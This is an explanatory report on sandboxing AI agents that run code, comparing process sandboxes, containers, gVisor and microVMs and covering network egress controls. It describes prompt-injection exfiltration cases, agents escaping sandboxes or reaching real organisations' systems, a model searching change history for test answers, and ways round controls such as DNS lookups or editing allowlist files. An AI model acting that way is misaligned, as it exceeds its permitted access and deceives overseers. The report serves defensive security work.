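# Sandboxing AI agents that run code, and reassessing sandbox strength as their capabilities grow

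## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what is it meant to prevent?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and services the code inside it can reach. Software developers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust, and more recently to run AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, install packages, edit files and call online services. Nobody can predict every command an agent will produce, and some will be mistaken or harmful. The sandbox limits the damage those commands can do. A container or a virtual machine usually separates the sandbox from the machine it runs on, which is called the host. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own operating system.

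### How an agent runs code

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a shell command that runs a project's tests. The harness may check this request against a set of rules or ask a person to approve it, and then passes it to a separate execution environment. The environment runs the command and returns any output, including error messages, as text. The harness adds that text to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a preset limit.

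The machinery for running an agent's code can be very simple. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave their models two tools, one that ran shell commands inside a container and one that submitted an answer. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the execution step as a single function that takes a tool's name and an input and returns a string. The harness does not depend on what kind of machine produced the string.

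The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the code it writes runs in the sandbox. So when people say an agent has escaped, they ordinarily mean that its commands took effect outside the sandbox, not that the model has copied itself to another computer.

### Where the harness sits

The harness can run inside the same sandbox as the model's commands or outside it, which matters because the harness tends to hold things worth stealing. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, has the harness handle model calls, tool routing, approvals and the record of the run, and recommends keeping billing and audit logs with the harness too. The sandbox gets the files, the commands and only narrow credentials. Putting the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for a prototype, but the model's code then runs within the same boundary as the software that is supposed to direct it.

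Anthropic learned this from the first version of its Managed Agents service, which kept everything in one container, so code that Claude generated ran next to access tokens. This exposed the service to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. An attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers decided against relying on weaker tokens because, as Anthropic explains, a weaker token protects only to the extent that someone has correctly guessed what Claude cannot do with it. Instead, they moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

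The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the same arrangement for its evaluations. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The separation is incomplete because Inspect still has to read the output from the sandbox. AISI lists as a future risk that an agent might use this output to attack Inspect's own code.

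A harness outside the sandbox can also weaken the boundary if it has authority to waive it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares two of the company's agents. Claude Code, a programming agent, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to enforce it for each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without protection. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, at first ran its whole loop inside a virtual machine, and nothing could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out as well, because the entire product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company judges the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network limits on any code the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but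 the design of the outside process now has to be secure too. Whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox matters because it can affect which secrets sit beside the generated code and whether anything can switch the boundary off.

### Three sources of risk

In the same account, Anthropic sorts the dangers by where they start.

- **User misuse.** A person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. A user might, for instance, have it run a destructive command that they do not understand.
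- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's change history for the answers to a coding test.
- **Outside attackers.** Someone reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connection. A poisoned instruction file in a public code repository can enter the model's context through a connector that has itself passed every malware check.

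A real case can fall into more than one category. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. Among routine-looking steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an external address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The researcher played an outside attacker, the employee entered the instruction, and Claude carried it out. Defences built into the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user appeared to want the transfer. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outbound transfer and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

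The main argument for a sandbox is that a file the agent cannot open stays safe whether a thief, a careless colleague or no person at all was behind the attempt to open it. However, the sandbox protects only what is outside it, so an agent with permission to change a folder can still ruin everything in that folder.

### How agents differ from other untrusted software

Much of ordinary computer security aims to stop an attacker from running code on a machine. Marchand and colleagues note that for an agent, code execution is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation". The remaining question is whether the code can get out of the sandbox.

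An agent's needs are also hard to specify in advance. An engineer sandboxing a document viewer can work out which files and system functions it uses and block the rest. AISI found that it could not do this for its evaluations, because it is difficult to predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals that its operators did not intend. The existing sandboxes it looked at were too limited; some, for example, ran Python code safely but allowed no access to the internet or a file system. Operators are therefore tempted to grant broad access at the start and leave it in place.

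Agents also differ from other software in how they respond when an action is blocked. A conventional program reports an error or crashes, and malicious software tries whatever alternatives its author wrote into it. An agent reads the error message and can write a different command in response. This ability is a large part of what makes agents useful, since it lets them work around problems such as a missing package, but it applies equally to obstacles that someone put there on purpose. In one test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model needed an email address, found that getting one required a phone number, tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and finally found an email provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic expects better models to make fewer plain mistakes but to be better at finding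 paths around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". If so, a rule that held because last year's model never tested it offers little assurance about the next model.

### Escape, open access and granted access

News coverage tends to call any incident of this kind an escape. Three different things can have happened, and they call for different repairs.

In a *sandbox escape*, an agent defeats the sandbox's boundary and reaches something outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The remedy for an escape is to repair the flaw and have another layer behind the one that failed.

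*Open access* means that the agent used a path that someone had left available by mistake. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's report, it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the network settings of a partner's test environment allowed it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No isolation software failed, and stronger isolation software would not have prevented the incidents. Checking every network path before the runs began could have prevented them. Anthropic has since committed to closer monitoring and stricter checks on its vendors.

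*Granted access* covers harm done through permissions the operator meant to give. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from the institute's other systems, and AISI states that this was not an escape. It responded by building finer network controls into these tests and requiring a positive justification for internet access each time. In a smaller case, Claude Cowork had permission to contact Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to work. Hidden instructions in a user's file led it to upload other files there, into an attacker's account. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," and now uses a filter to reject requests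 that carry a key other than the user's.

An escape can be harder to tell apart from open access than these cases suggest. Marchand and colleagues count an escape as successful when the agent reads a file on the host that lies outside the container, and several of their test containers are easy to leave because they were set up with excessive privileges or an exposed control interface. They also cite a 2024 incident in which OpenAI's o1 model found such an interface exposed on a test machine and used it to start new containers and read protected files. That incident could reasonably be classed as either an escape or open access. A workable test is whether the agent had to get past a barrier. An agent given a live internet connection can simply use it, but to leave a badly configured container it has to find a weakness and exploit it. Published counts of "escapes" do not all define the term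 the same way, so it is worth checking the definitions before comparing them.

### Older forms of the problem

The difficulty with granted access is more than fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it could not pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but he judged this rule "quite impractical" and listed six ways in which information could leak under anything less strict. Some used files, and one hid a message in the figures on the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. Another used a covert channel, meaning one never intended for communication. The program could vary its load on the machine while an accomplice watched the machine slow down and speed up. Cowork's connection to Anthropic's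 servers is similar to the bill, because it has to stay open for the service to function. Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access that the job requires. They valued it chiefly because it limits the harm from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. They also advised that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because if the rules miss a case, somebody soon notices a mistaken refusal, whereas an unintended permission may go unnoticed for years.

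In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) applied these ideas to future AI systems of human-level or greater intelligence. They graded containment by how much inconvenience researchers would accept. Heavy containment might restrict a system's output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. Medium containment adds modest costs, for example through specialised hardware. Light containment consists of the virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes that developers will tolerate when they do not expect a system to be dangerous. They found that no existing sandboxing tool had been designed to contain an intelligent system, and that every major one they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They therefore proposed combining dissimilar tools, so that a single flaw would not defeat all the containment.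 They saw containment as a way to test AI safely while researchers worked on making it trustworthy, not as a permanent solution. On their scale, the containers, virtual machines and network filters that Anthropic now puts around its commercial agents all count as light containment.

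## How do containers and virtual machines separate an agent from its host?

Containers and virtual machines differ in which kernel the agent's code uses. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to hardware, memory and files. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a *system call*, which the kernel carries out or refuses. In a container, the agent's system calls go to the host's kernel, whereas in a virtual machine they go to a second kernel inside the sandbox. Sandboxes are usually ranked as stronger the less of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

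### Process sandboxes

The lightest design runs the agent as an ordinary program and has the operating system restrict it. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock do it on Linux. The agent shares the host's kernel, installed software and often most of its files. The kernel enforces the boundary by checking the agent's requests against a policy. A typical policy lets the agent read widely but write only in the project folder and connect to the network only with permission. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, found that most sandboxes on the market, including those that ship with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build, rely on controls like these or on a programming language's own runtime.

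A kernel bug can break such a sandbox, because the agent's code can attack the kernel through any system call the policy permits. A gap in the policy can also defeat it, for instance if the agent may read a folder that holds a password. Prasakis declines to rank Seatbelt against a microVM (a stripped-down virtual machine) because the answer depends on the attack. A strict Seatbelt policy protects a password file from an agent that simply tries to read it, while a virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached does not. The virtual machine is much better against someone with a working exploit for the host's kernel.

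### Standard containers

A container also uses the host's kernel, but it gives a group of processes their own view of the system. Docker and similar tools build this view from several Linux features.

*Namespaces* control what a process can see. A process in a container sees only the container's files, processes and network connections, and cannot refer to the host's. *Control groups* limit how much a process can use, such as memory, processor time or the number of new processes, which stops a runaway script from using up the host's resources. *Linux capabilities*, which are unrelated to the capabilities of AI models, divide up the powers of root, the administrator account. A container can, for example, keep the power to change a file's owner but lose the power to load new code into the kernel. With *seccomp*, the kernel checks each system call against a list and refuses any that the list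 does not allow. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 361 system calls that Docker's default list allowed unconditionally in a release from May 2026.

All these features are part of the host's kernel, so the kernel that enforces the isolation is also the target of attacks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 2026, though code in a container can reach only some of them.

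The container runtime, the program that sets a container up, is a second point of failure. Of the 16 vulnerabilities ever published in runc, the runtime that Docker uses, 13 could allow an escape. Three that were published together in November 2025 came from the way runc handles special system files while it prepares a container. A badly timed change during this step can redirect an operation to the host. The maintainers released fixes the same day, but similar mistakes had caused runc vulnerabilities in 2019 and 2023.

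### Hardened containers

Container hardening removes privileges, system calls and interfaces that the container does not need. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a container for a coding agent with these settings:

- The agent runs as an ordinary user, and a user namespace maps accounts in the container to different accounts on the host.
- The container's own file system is read-only.
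- The container has no Linux capabilities.
- Its processes cannot gain new privileges, for instance by starting a program that normally runs as root.
- It can run at most 200 processes and has a fixed budget of memory and processor time.

Operators can add a shorter seccomp list and a profile for AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux security systems that restrict what a program may do even when it runs as root. They should also keep Docker's control socket out of the container. Programs use this socket to tell Docker to start new containers, and *Isolation layers*, a page in Docker's product documentation, warns that mounting the host's socket in a container gives an agent full access to the user's environment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because a sandbox shared between users can carry material from one user's session into the next.

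A hardened container still shares the host's kernel, but an attacker can reach less of it. This rules out many known exploits but not all. The designers of the coding-agent container above did not consider it secure enough for general use. They run it only for jobs that need a graphics processor, which is awkward to connect to a virtual machine, and use a virtual machine for everything else.

### Userspace kernels

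gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The substitute is called Sentry and runs as an ordinary program. It receives the agent's system calls, carries out most of them itself, and makes a narrower set of calls to the host's kernel when it has to. A seccomp filter limits Sentry to 84 kinds of system call. An attacker would usually have to take over Sentry first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that those 84 calls reach.

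A gap in the filter could also let an attacker through. In the only published escape from gVisor, in 2018, the filter allowed a system call that could rename files on the host. Releases since March 2019 include the fix. In the two years to May 2026, researchers published three more gVisor vulnerabilities. Two leaked information about the host, and the third had effects only inside the sandbox.

*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. That is true of the design, but gVisor has a better record on escapes over those two years than two well-known microVM systems.

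### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, on simulated hardware. A hypervisor uses processor features to keep the machine's memory separate from the host's, and supplies virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Code that takes complete control of the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device, or a connection the operator set up, such as a shared folder. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for its own engineers, describes this boundary as materially stronger than a container's because the usual container-escape bugs do not affect it.

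A microVM has few virtual devices and starts quickly. Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, and Kata Containers puts a small virtual machine around each container or group of containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, gives two reasons for choosing Firecracker: it provides the strongest isolation among the options that start fast enough to give every job its own machine, and it lets the host decide exactly which channels the guest gets.

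A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer than a microVM does, which suits an agent that has to operate a desktop. CUA, one of the products Prasakis surveyed, starts entire macOS machines for this purpose. A full virtual machine is not necessarily a stronger sandbox than a microVM, because every additional virtual device gives the guest more code to attack.

Firecracker had two published vulnerabilities in 2026 that could help code cross to the host. One let a virtual device write outside its assigned memory. The other let a helper program meant to confine Firecracker overwrite files on the host. The virtual disk in Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM system, had that system's first escape-type vulnerability in May 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published attack that used any of the three to take over a host, and the maintainers released a fix for each vulnerability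 on the day they announced it.

Docker's microVM product for coding agents, Docker Sandboxes, shows how much a virtual machine can still share with its host. Each agent gets its own kernel. It also gets its own Docker Engine, the software that builds and runs containers, because coding agents often need to do both. The agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. However, the command that starts an agent gives the sandbox full write access to the current project folder on the host by default. Programs in the sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard and have the host sign data with the user's login keys, although they cannot read the keys.

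The project folder is the largest of these openings. Developer tools run some files in a project automatically, for instance when the user commits a change or opens the folder in an editor. An agent can edit those files inside the sandbox, and the user's tools then run them on the host, so the agent's code can get out without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker advises users to review such files as they would a stranger's contribution. It also offers a mode in which the agent can read the original folder but can only change a private copy.

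### A comparison of five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public comparison of these designs as products for running AI-written code. They installed five products with default settings on one Linux server and compared six properties: how much of the host each product exposes, what it reveals about the host, which of seven hardening measures an operator can add, its published vulnerabilities, how quickly fixes reach users, and how thoroughly its developers fuzz it. Fuzzing means feeding a program many odd inputs to find ones that make it fail.

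| Product | Isolation | Kinds of system call made to the host | Details of the host revealed (28 checks) | Vulnerabilities in two years (escape-type) | Isolation software at May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | Firecracker microVM | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | Current |
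| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| daytona | runc container | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

The table shows the system calls that each product's isolation software made to the host's kernel during 100 runs of a small data-analysis script. By this measure, the microVMs expose the kernel least, the container exposes it most, and gVisor is in between. The checks for leaked host details give the same order. Daytona's container revealed the host's processor model, total memory and disk serial numbers.

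A third test measured whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and daytona, and 12 in arrakis. These scores do not directly compare how exposed the hosts are, because code in a microVM mostly reaches its own guest kernel, where an exploit would give it control of the guest and not of the host. The microVMs microsandbox and arrakis therefore do not necessarily expose their hosts as much as daytona, a container, even though they score the same or worse. Arrakis does have a weakness here, since its default setup lets ordinary programs in the guest use an interface for creating further virtual machines.

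Some of the largest differences come from the companies that package the isolation software. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which switches off the default seccomp and AppArmor protections, and its users cannot apply five of the seven hardening measures without changing the product's source code. Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through twelve newer releases, so it still had the virtual-disk flaw a week after the fix came out, and another serious flaw 90 days after its fix. The default version in self-hosted e2b had lacked the fix for Firecracker's memory flaw for at least 44 days. Daytona was up to date, although it had the weakest boundary of the five.

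The number of published vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. libkrun has no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so they treat its safety as unmeasured. gVisor is the only one of the five isolation systems with continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzz test for the virtual disk, but their automatic checks compiled the test but never ran it. An outside security researcher found the flaw by hand.

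Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine the measures into an overall ranking. On resistance to escape, they give only gVisor a pass without reservations, though they regard microVMs as the stronger class of design. They assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, so the results reveal little about how well the products keep a cloud provider's customers apart. They also attacked none of the products, so the results can't show how well an AI agent would do against each boundary. When the study appeared, the escape tests of Marchand and colleagues couldn't show this either, because they covered only Docker-type containers.

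### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main products, and it based those choices as much on the users as on the strength of the isolation. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. No user's computer is at risk, so the company focuses on protecting its own systems and keeping customers isolated from one another. It trusted gVisor because skilled attackers had been testing it for years, and spent its review effort on the newer software around it.

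Claude Code needs a developer's own files and tools to be useful, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first it asked permission before each command, file change or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Claude can work inside it largely without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Anthropic accepted a light boundary partly because most users are programmers who can read a shell command and judge the remaining requests. That argument has since weakened. According to Anthropic's release notes *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), Claude Code now defaults to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier makes most of these decisions. In May, Anthropic estimated that the classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions, and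 described it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

Claude Cowork's users are less likely to be able to read shell commands, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine, which does not depend on their judgement. The user's passwords stay in the host's keychain. Anthropic wrote in May that the only host files visible to the machine were those in the user's chosen folder and a settings folder. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI escaped the machine on a Mac in July by combining a flaw in the guest's kernel with a writable connection to the host's whole file system, and that Anthropic has since addressed the problem.

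By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, according to the company's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The local virtual machine remained for existing desktop installations, but individual subscribers could use it only for tasks they had started on their own device before 6 October. The move takes the agent's code off the user's computer, but any local files it opens now pass through Anthropic's servers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's May article because sandbox makers seldom document their products well enough for him to know how far to trust them. His complaint also applies to the cloud version of Cowork, because the overview does not say whether a container or a virtual machine isolates its sessions.

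### What stronger isolation costs

Virtual machines take longer to start than containers, but the difference is usually too small to decide between them. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured the total time to reach a running container as 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers and 2.4 for Firecracker. They work for Edera, which sells a competing product, so their figures need some caution. Downloading software can take much longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a container that had to fetch three large Python packages over a network took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, with a package already loaded, took less than half a second.

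Saved copies help less when an agent's needs change during a task. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent asked for new packages after its first step. Some services keep a pool of sandboxes running so that a new session can begin at once. For very short jobs, even an ordinary container's overhead can be too large. *Sandlock* (2026) argues this for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and proposes a process sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

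Memory is a larger overhead when many agents share a server, because each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel, whereas containers share one. In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) found another problem, specific to agents. A microVM takes up a lot of memory when the agent runs a demanding tool, then keeps it while the agent waits for the model's next reply. They changed the system so that the guest reports which memory it no longer needs. On six tasks with three coding agents, this reduced memory use by 34 to 45% and made runs 1 to 5% longer.

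gVisor's main costs are speed and compatibility. In one hospital-sector deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence 20 to 40% slower. Neither mattered much to an agent that waited between half a second and three seconds for each reply from its model. Compilers and other build tools can suffer more, because they make many system calls and sometimes depend on details that Sentry handles differently. gVisor also refuses some newer system calls outright, so a program that needs them will not run.

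Virtual machines can have a speed advantage on a busy server. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which one sandbox did steady memory work while up to seven others started competing for memory. Sandboxes running under runc and gVisor slowed as the competition grew, because they depended on the same parts of the host's kernel. The Firecracker virtual machine started slowly but kept a constant pace.

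A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the organisation's own security software. Many companies install endpoint detection tools, which watch the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. A tool running on the host can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and cannot inspect the commands inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs, but acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. The cloud version does not solve this, because the agent then works on computers that don't have the company's security software. A process sandbox leaves the agent's activity visible to the host, which is an advantage where live monitoring is required.

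Many people do without a sandbox because setting one up is inconvenient. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly through his professional and university contacts, and found that fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He treats the figure as anecdotal. His respondents named obstacles including difficult installation, having to set up their tools and logins again, and trouble moving files in and out.

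## How is an agent's network access restricted?

A container or virtual machine isolates an agent's code from the host, but it does not control what the code does with an open network connection. An agent in a well-isolated virtual machine can still send out the files it received for its task. It can also access other people's systems, as agents did in AISI's tests. Preventing this requires egress control, which restricts the outbound connections a sandbox can make.

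An open connection also lets harmful material in. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, in its documentation for the coding agent Codex, warns that an agent may follow hidden instructions on a web page, or bring in malware, insecure code or code with a restrictive licence. Network limits and file limits depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's sandbox explains that an agent under an attacker's control could send out private login keys if the network is open. If the network is closed but the agent can change any file, it could gain a connection by tampering with a program that runs outside the sandbox.

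### No network access

The strictest option is to give the sandbox no network connection. An offline agent can still edit code, run installed software, and run tests that don't need the network. It can't download a missing package, query a remote database, or send its finished changes to a shared server. The inability to download packages would alone interrupt many jobs, since agents often request new ones partway through.

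The cloud version of Codex reduces this problem by splitting each job into two phases. A setup script first installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. The agent then works offline, unless the user has turned on internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex is also offline by default on a user's own computer, where the operating system enforces the limit and the agent must ask before running a command that needs the network. The two-phase design works well when a project's dependencies are known in advance, but it doesn't help an agent that finds halfway through that it needs something else. A malicious package can also still do harm during setup, while the network is on.

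A network access setting called "None" may still leave some connections open. In Claude Code's cloud service, package installation fails at this setting, even during setup. However, Anthropic states that the setting does not control traffic to GitHub, to connectors the user has enabled for other services, or to most sites for which the user has stored a key, because this traffic takes separate routes. The GitHub route has its own limits, such as blocking programmatic requests about repositories the user has not attached to the session. Anyone who wants the agent fully offline has to check these routes as well.

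### Allowlists

A looser arrangement blocks every destination except those on an allowlist. A job that needs an unlisted address stops until somebody adds it. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *Using docker sbx to run Claude Code sandboxes*, an engineer asks Claude, running in a Docker Sandbox, to download a container image from the university's own server. The sandbox blocks the request because no rule allows that server, but the only error is "403 Forbidden", which could equally mean that the server requires a login. The engineer has to read the policy log on the host to find the cause, then allows two domains there and asks Claude to try again.

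OpenAI says that finding the right domains to allow can take trial and error. GitHub makes this easier for users of its Copilot cloud agent by showing a warning beside the agent's proposed changes when the firewall blocks a request. The warning lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

An allowlist can be narrower than a whole domain. GitHub accepts entries for a single path, so a company can open one project's folder on its package server without opening the others. Codex's cloud service can restrict the agent to the types of web request normally used for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, although a read request can still carry some data in its URL. For agents that run as automated workflows on GitHub, *Network Permissions* describes a default allowlist that covers only basic infrastructure. Users open the package sources for each programming language separately,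 and a blocked entry overrides an allowed one.

Allowlists can also fail through misconfiguration. In the cloud version of Docker Sandboxes, an administrator can apply several policies at once. Docker warns that if an administrator combines the "Balanced" policy, which has an allowlist, with the "Open" policy, every destination stays reachable because "Open" allows them all.

### Filtering proxies

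A filtering proxy is a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf and checks each one against the allowlist. It is most effective when the sandbox has no other route out. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs each command in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. The proxy runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox.

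This design blocks some legitimate work. Most database drivers, and the remote-login program ssh when used by itself, ignore the settings that direct programs to the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. Anthropic's documentation suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. A user who does this can give up far more protection than the job requires.

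By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the host name that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist, because the proxy relies on the name the code supplies. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but the operator must install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users substitute such a proxy, but its own domain rules then stop applying to traffic that goes through the substitute.

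### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

A network rule offers little protection if the sandboxed code can change it. An agent with administrator rights inside a Docker Sandbox could switch off a firewall that ran there, but Docker's proxy runs on the host. In Cambridge's trial, Claude can't widen its own network access, even if the user asks it to, because the command that changes the network policy isn't available inside the sandbox and Claude has no route to the service behind that command.

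Engineers at the University of Cambridge found a slower way for an agent to get around its network restrictions. They keep each project's extra allowed domains in a file in the project folder, which the agent can edit. A domain the agent adds doesn't affect the current sandbox, but the next sandbox built from the file will allow it. The university still prefers the file to commands typed on one engineer's machine, because a colleague sees each new domain when reviewing changes to the project. The protection then depends on someone reading those changes before building another sandbox.

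Some controls cover only part of what an agent does. GitHub's firewall applies to programs that Copilot starts through its shell tool, but not to setup steps or to MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and data. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. In Claude Code, when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to whatever approval the user's settings require. Administrators can disable these retries.

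### Name lookup and internal services

Before a program connects to a domain, it normally queries a name server for the domain's numerical address. The name server may forward the query to servers that outsiders run, so a lookup can send a message to the outside world even if the program never opens a connection.

Before version 0.33.0, Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups, so code in a sandbox could use lookups to send data out, according to *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws. The fault was in the sandbox's built-in name server, which forwarded all lookups without checking them against the policy, and not in the virtual machine. Docker's *Default security posture* now describes a name server that enforces the policy. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company that also sells sandboxes, has a "deny-all" setting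 that blocks name lookups too.

Access to internal services needs restricting too, because they often accept requests from any program that can reach them. Many cloud machines can fetch information about themselves, sometimes including credentials, from a metadata service at a fixed local address. A developer's computer may run a debugger that accepts commands from any local program without a password. Code that reaches such a service can use it to act outside the sandbox.

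Checking the domain name is not enough to prevent this, because whoever controls a name can point it at an internal address. Claude Code's proxy looks up each approved name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to a metadata service, but it allows names that resolve to a private company network. Codex has an optional proxy that also blocks private networks, unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort because the address behind a name can change afterward. It recommends additional controls at a lower layer where hostile name servers are a concern.

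### Package mirrors

A package mirror is a server inside an organisation that keeps copies of software packages, so an agent can install what it needs without contacting a public registry. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) uses an internal package registry as its example of an address that a company might allow for every project. The company can also turn off the recommended list of public registries and stop individual projects from adding their own allowed addresses. With those settings, commands under the firewall can install packages only from the company's server and the GitHub addresses that Copilot always needs.

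An agent that depends on a mirror can't install a package that nobody has copied there. Some installers also fail because they download further files from other sites. Mirrors that fetch missing packages on request avoid part of this problem, but they need an internet connection and accept requests from untrusted code. This makes them part of the sandbox's boundary, and a package proxy failed in OpenAI's July 2026 escape. A mirror also doesn't make packages safer unless someone checks the ones that enter it.

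### The Cowork case

Claude Cowork had an egress allowlist, but an attack still sent a user's files to someone else's account because it needed only approved destinations. The security company PromptArmor published the attack in January 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called it a "creative workaround".

The allowlist had to include the domain of Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's customers can also store files through that domain, and the key in each request determines whose storage receives the file. The instructions hidden in the user's file included the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because it checked only whether the domain was on the list, not which account would receive the file. Anthropic notes that this proxy was its own custom software, whereas the established isolation tools around it did not fail.

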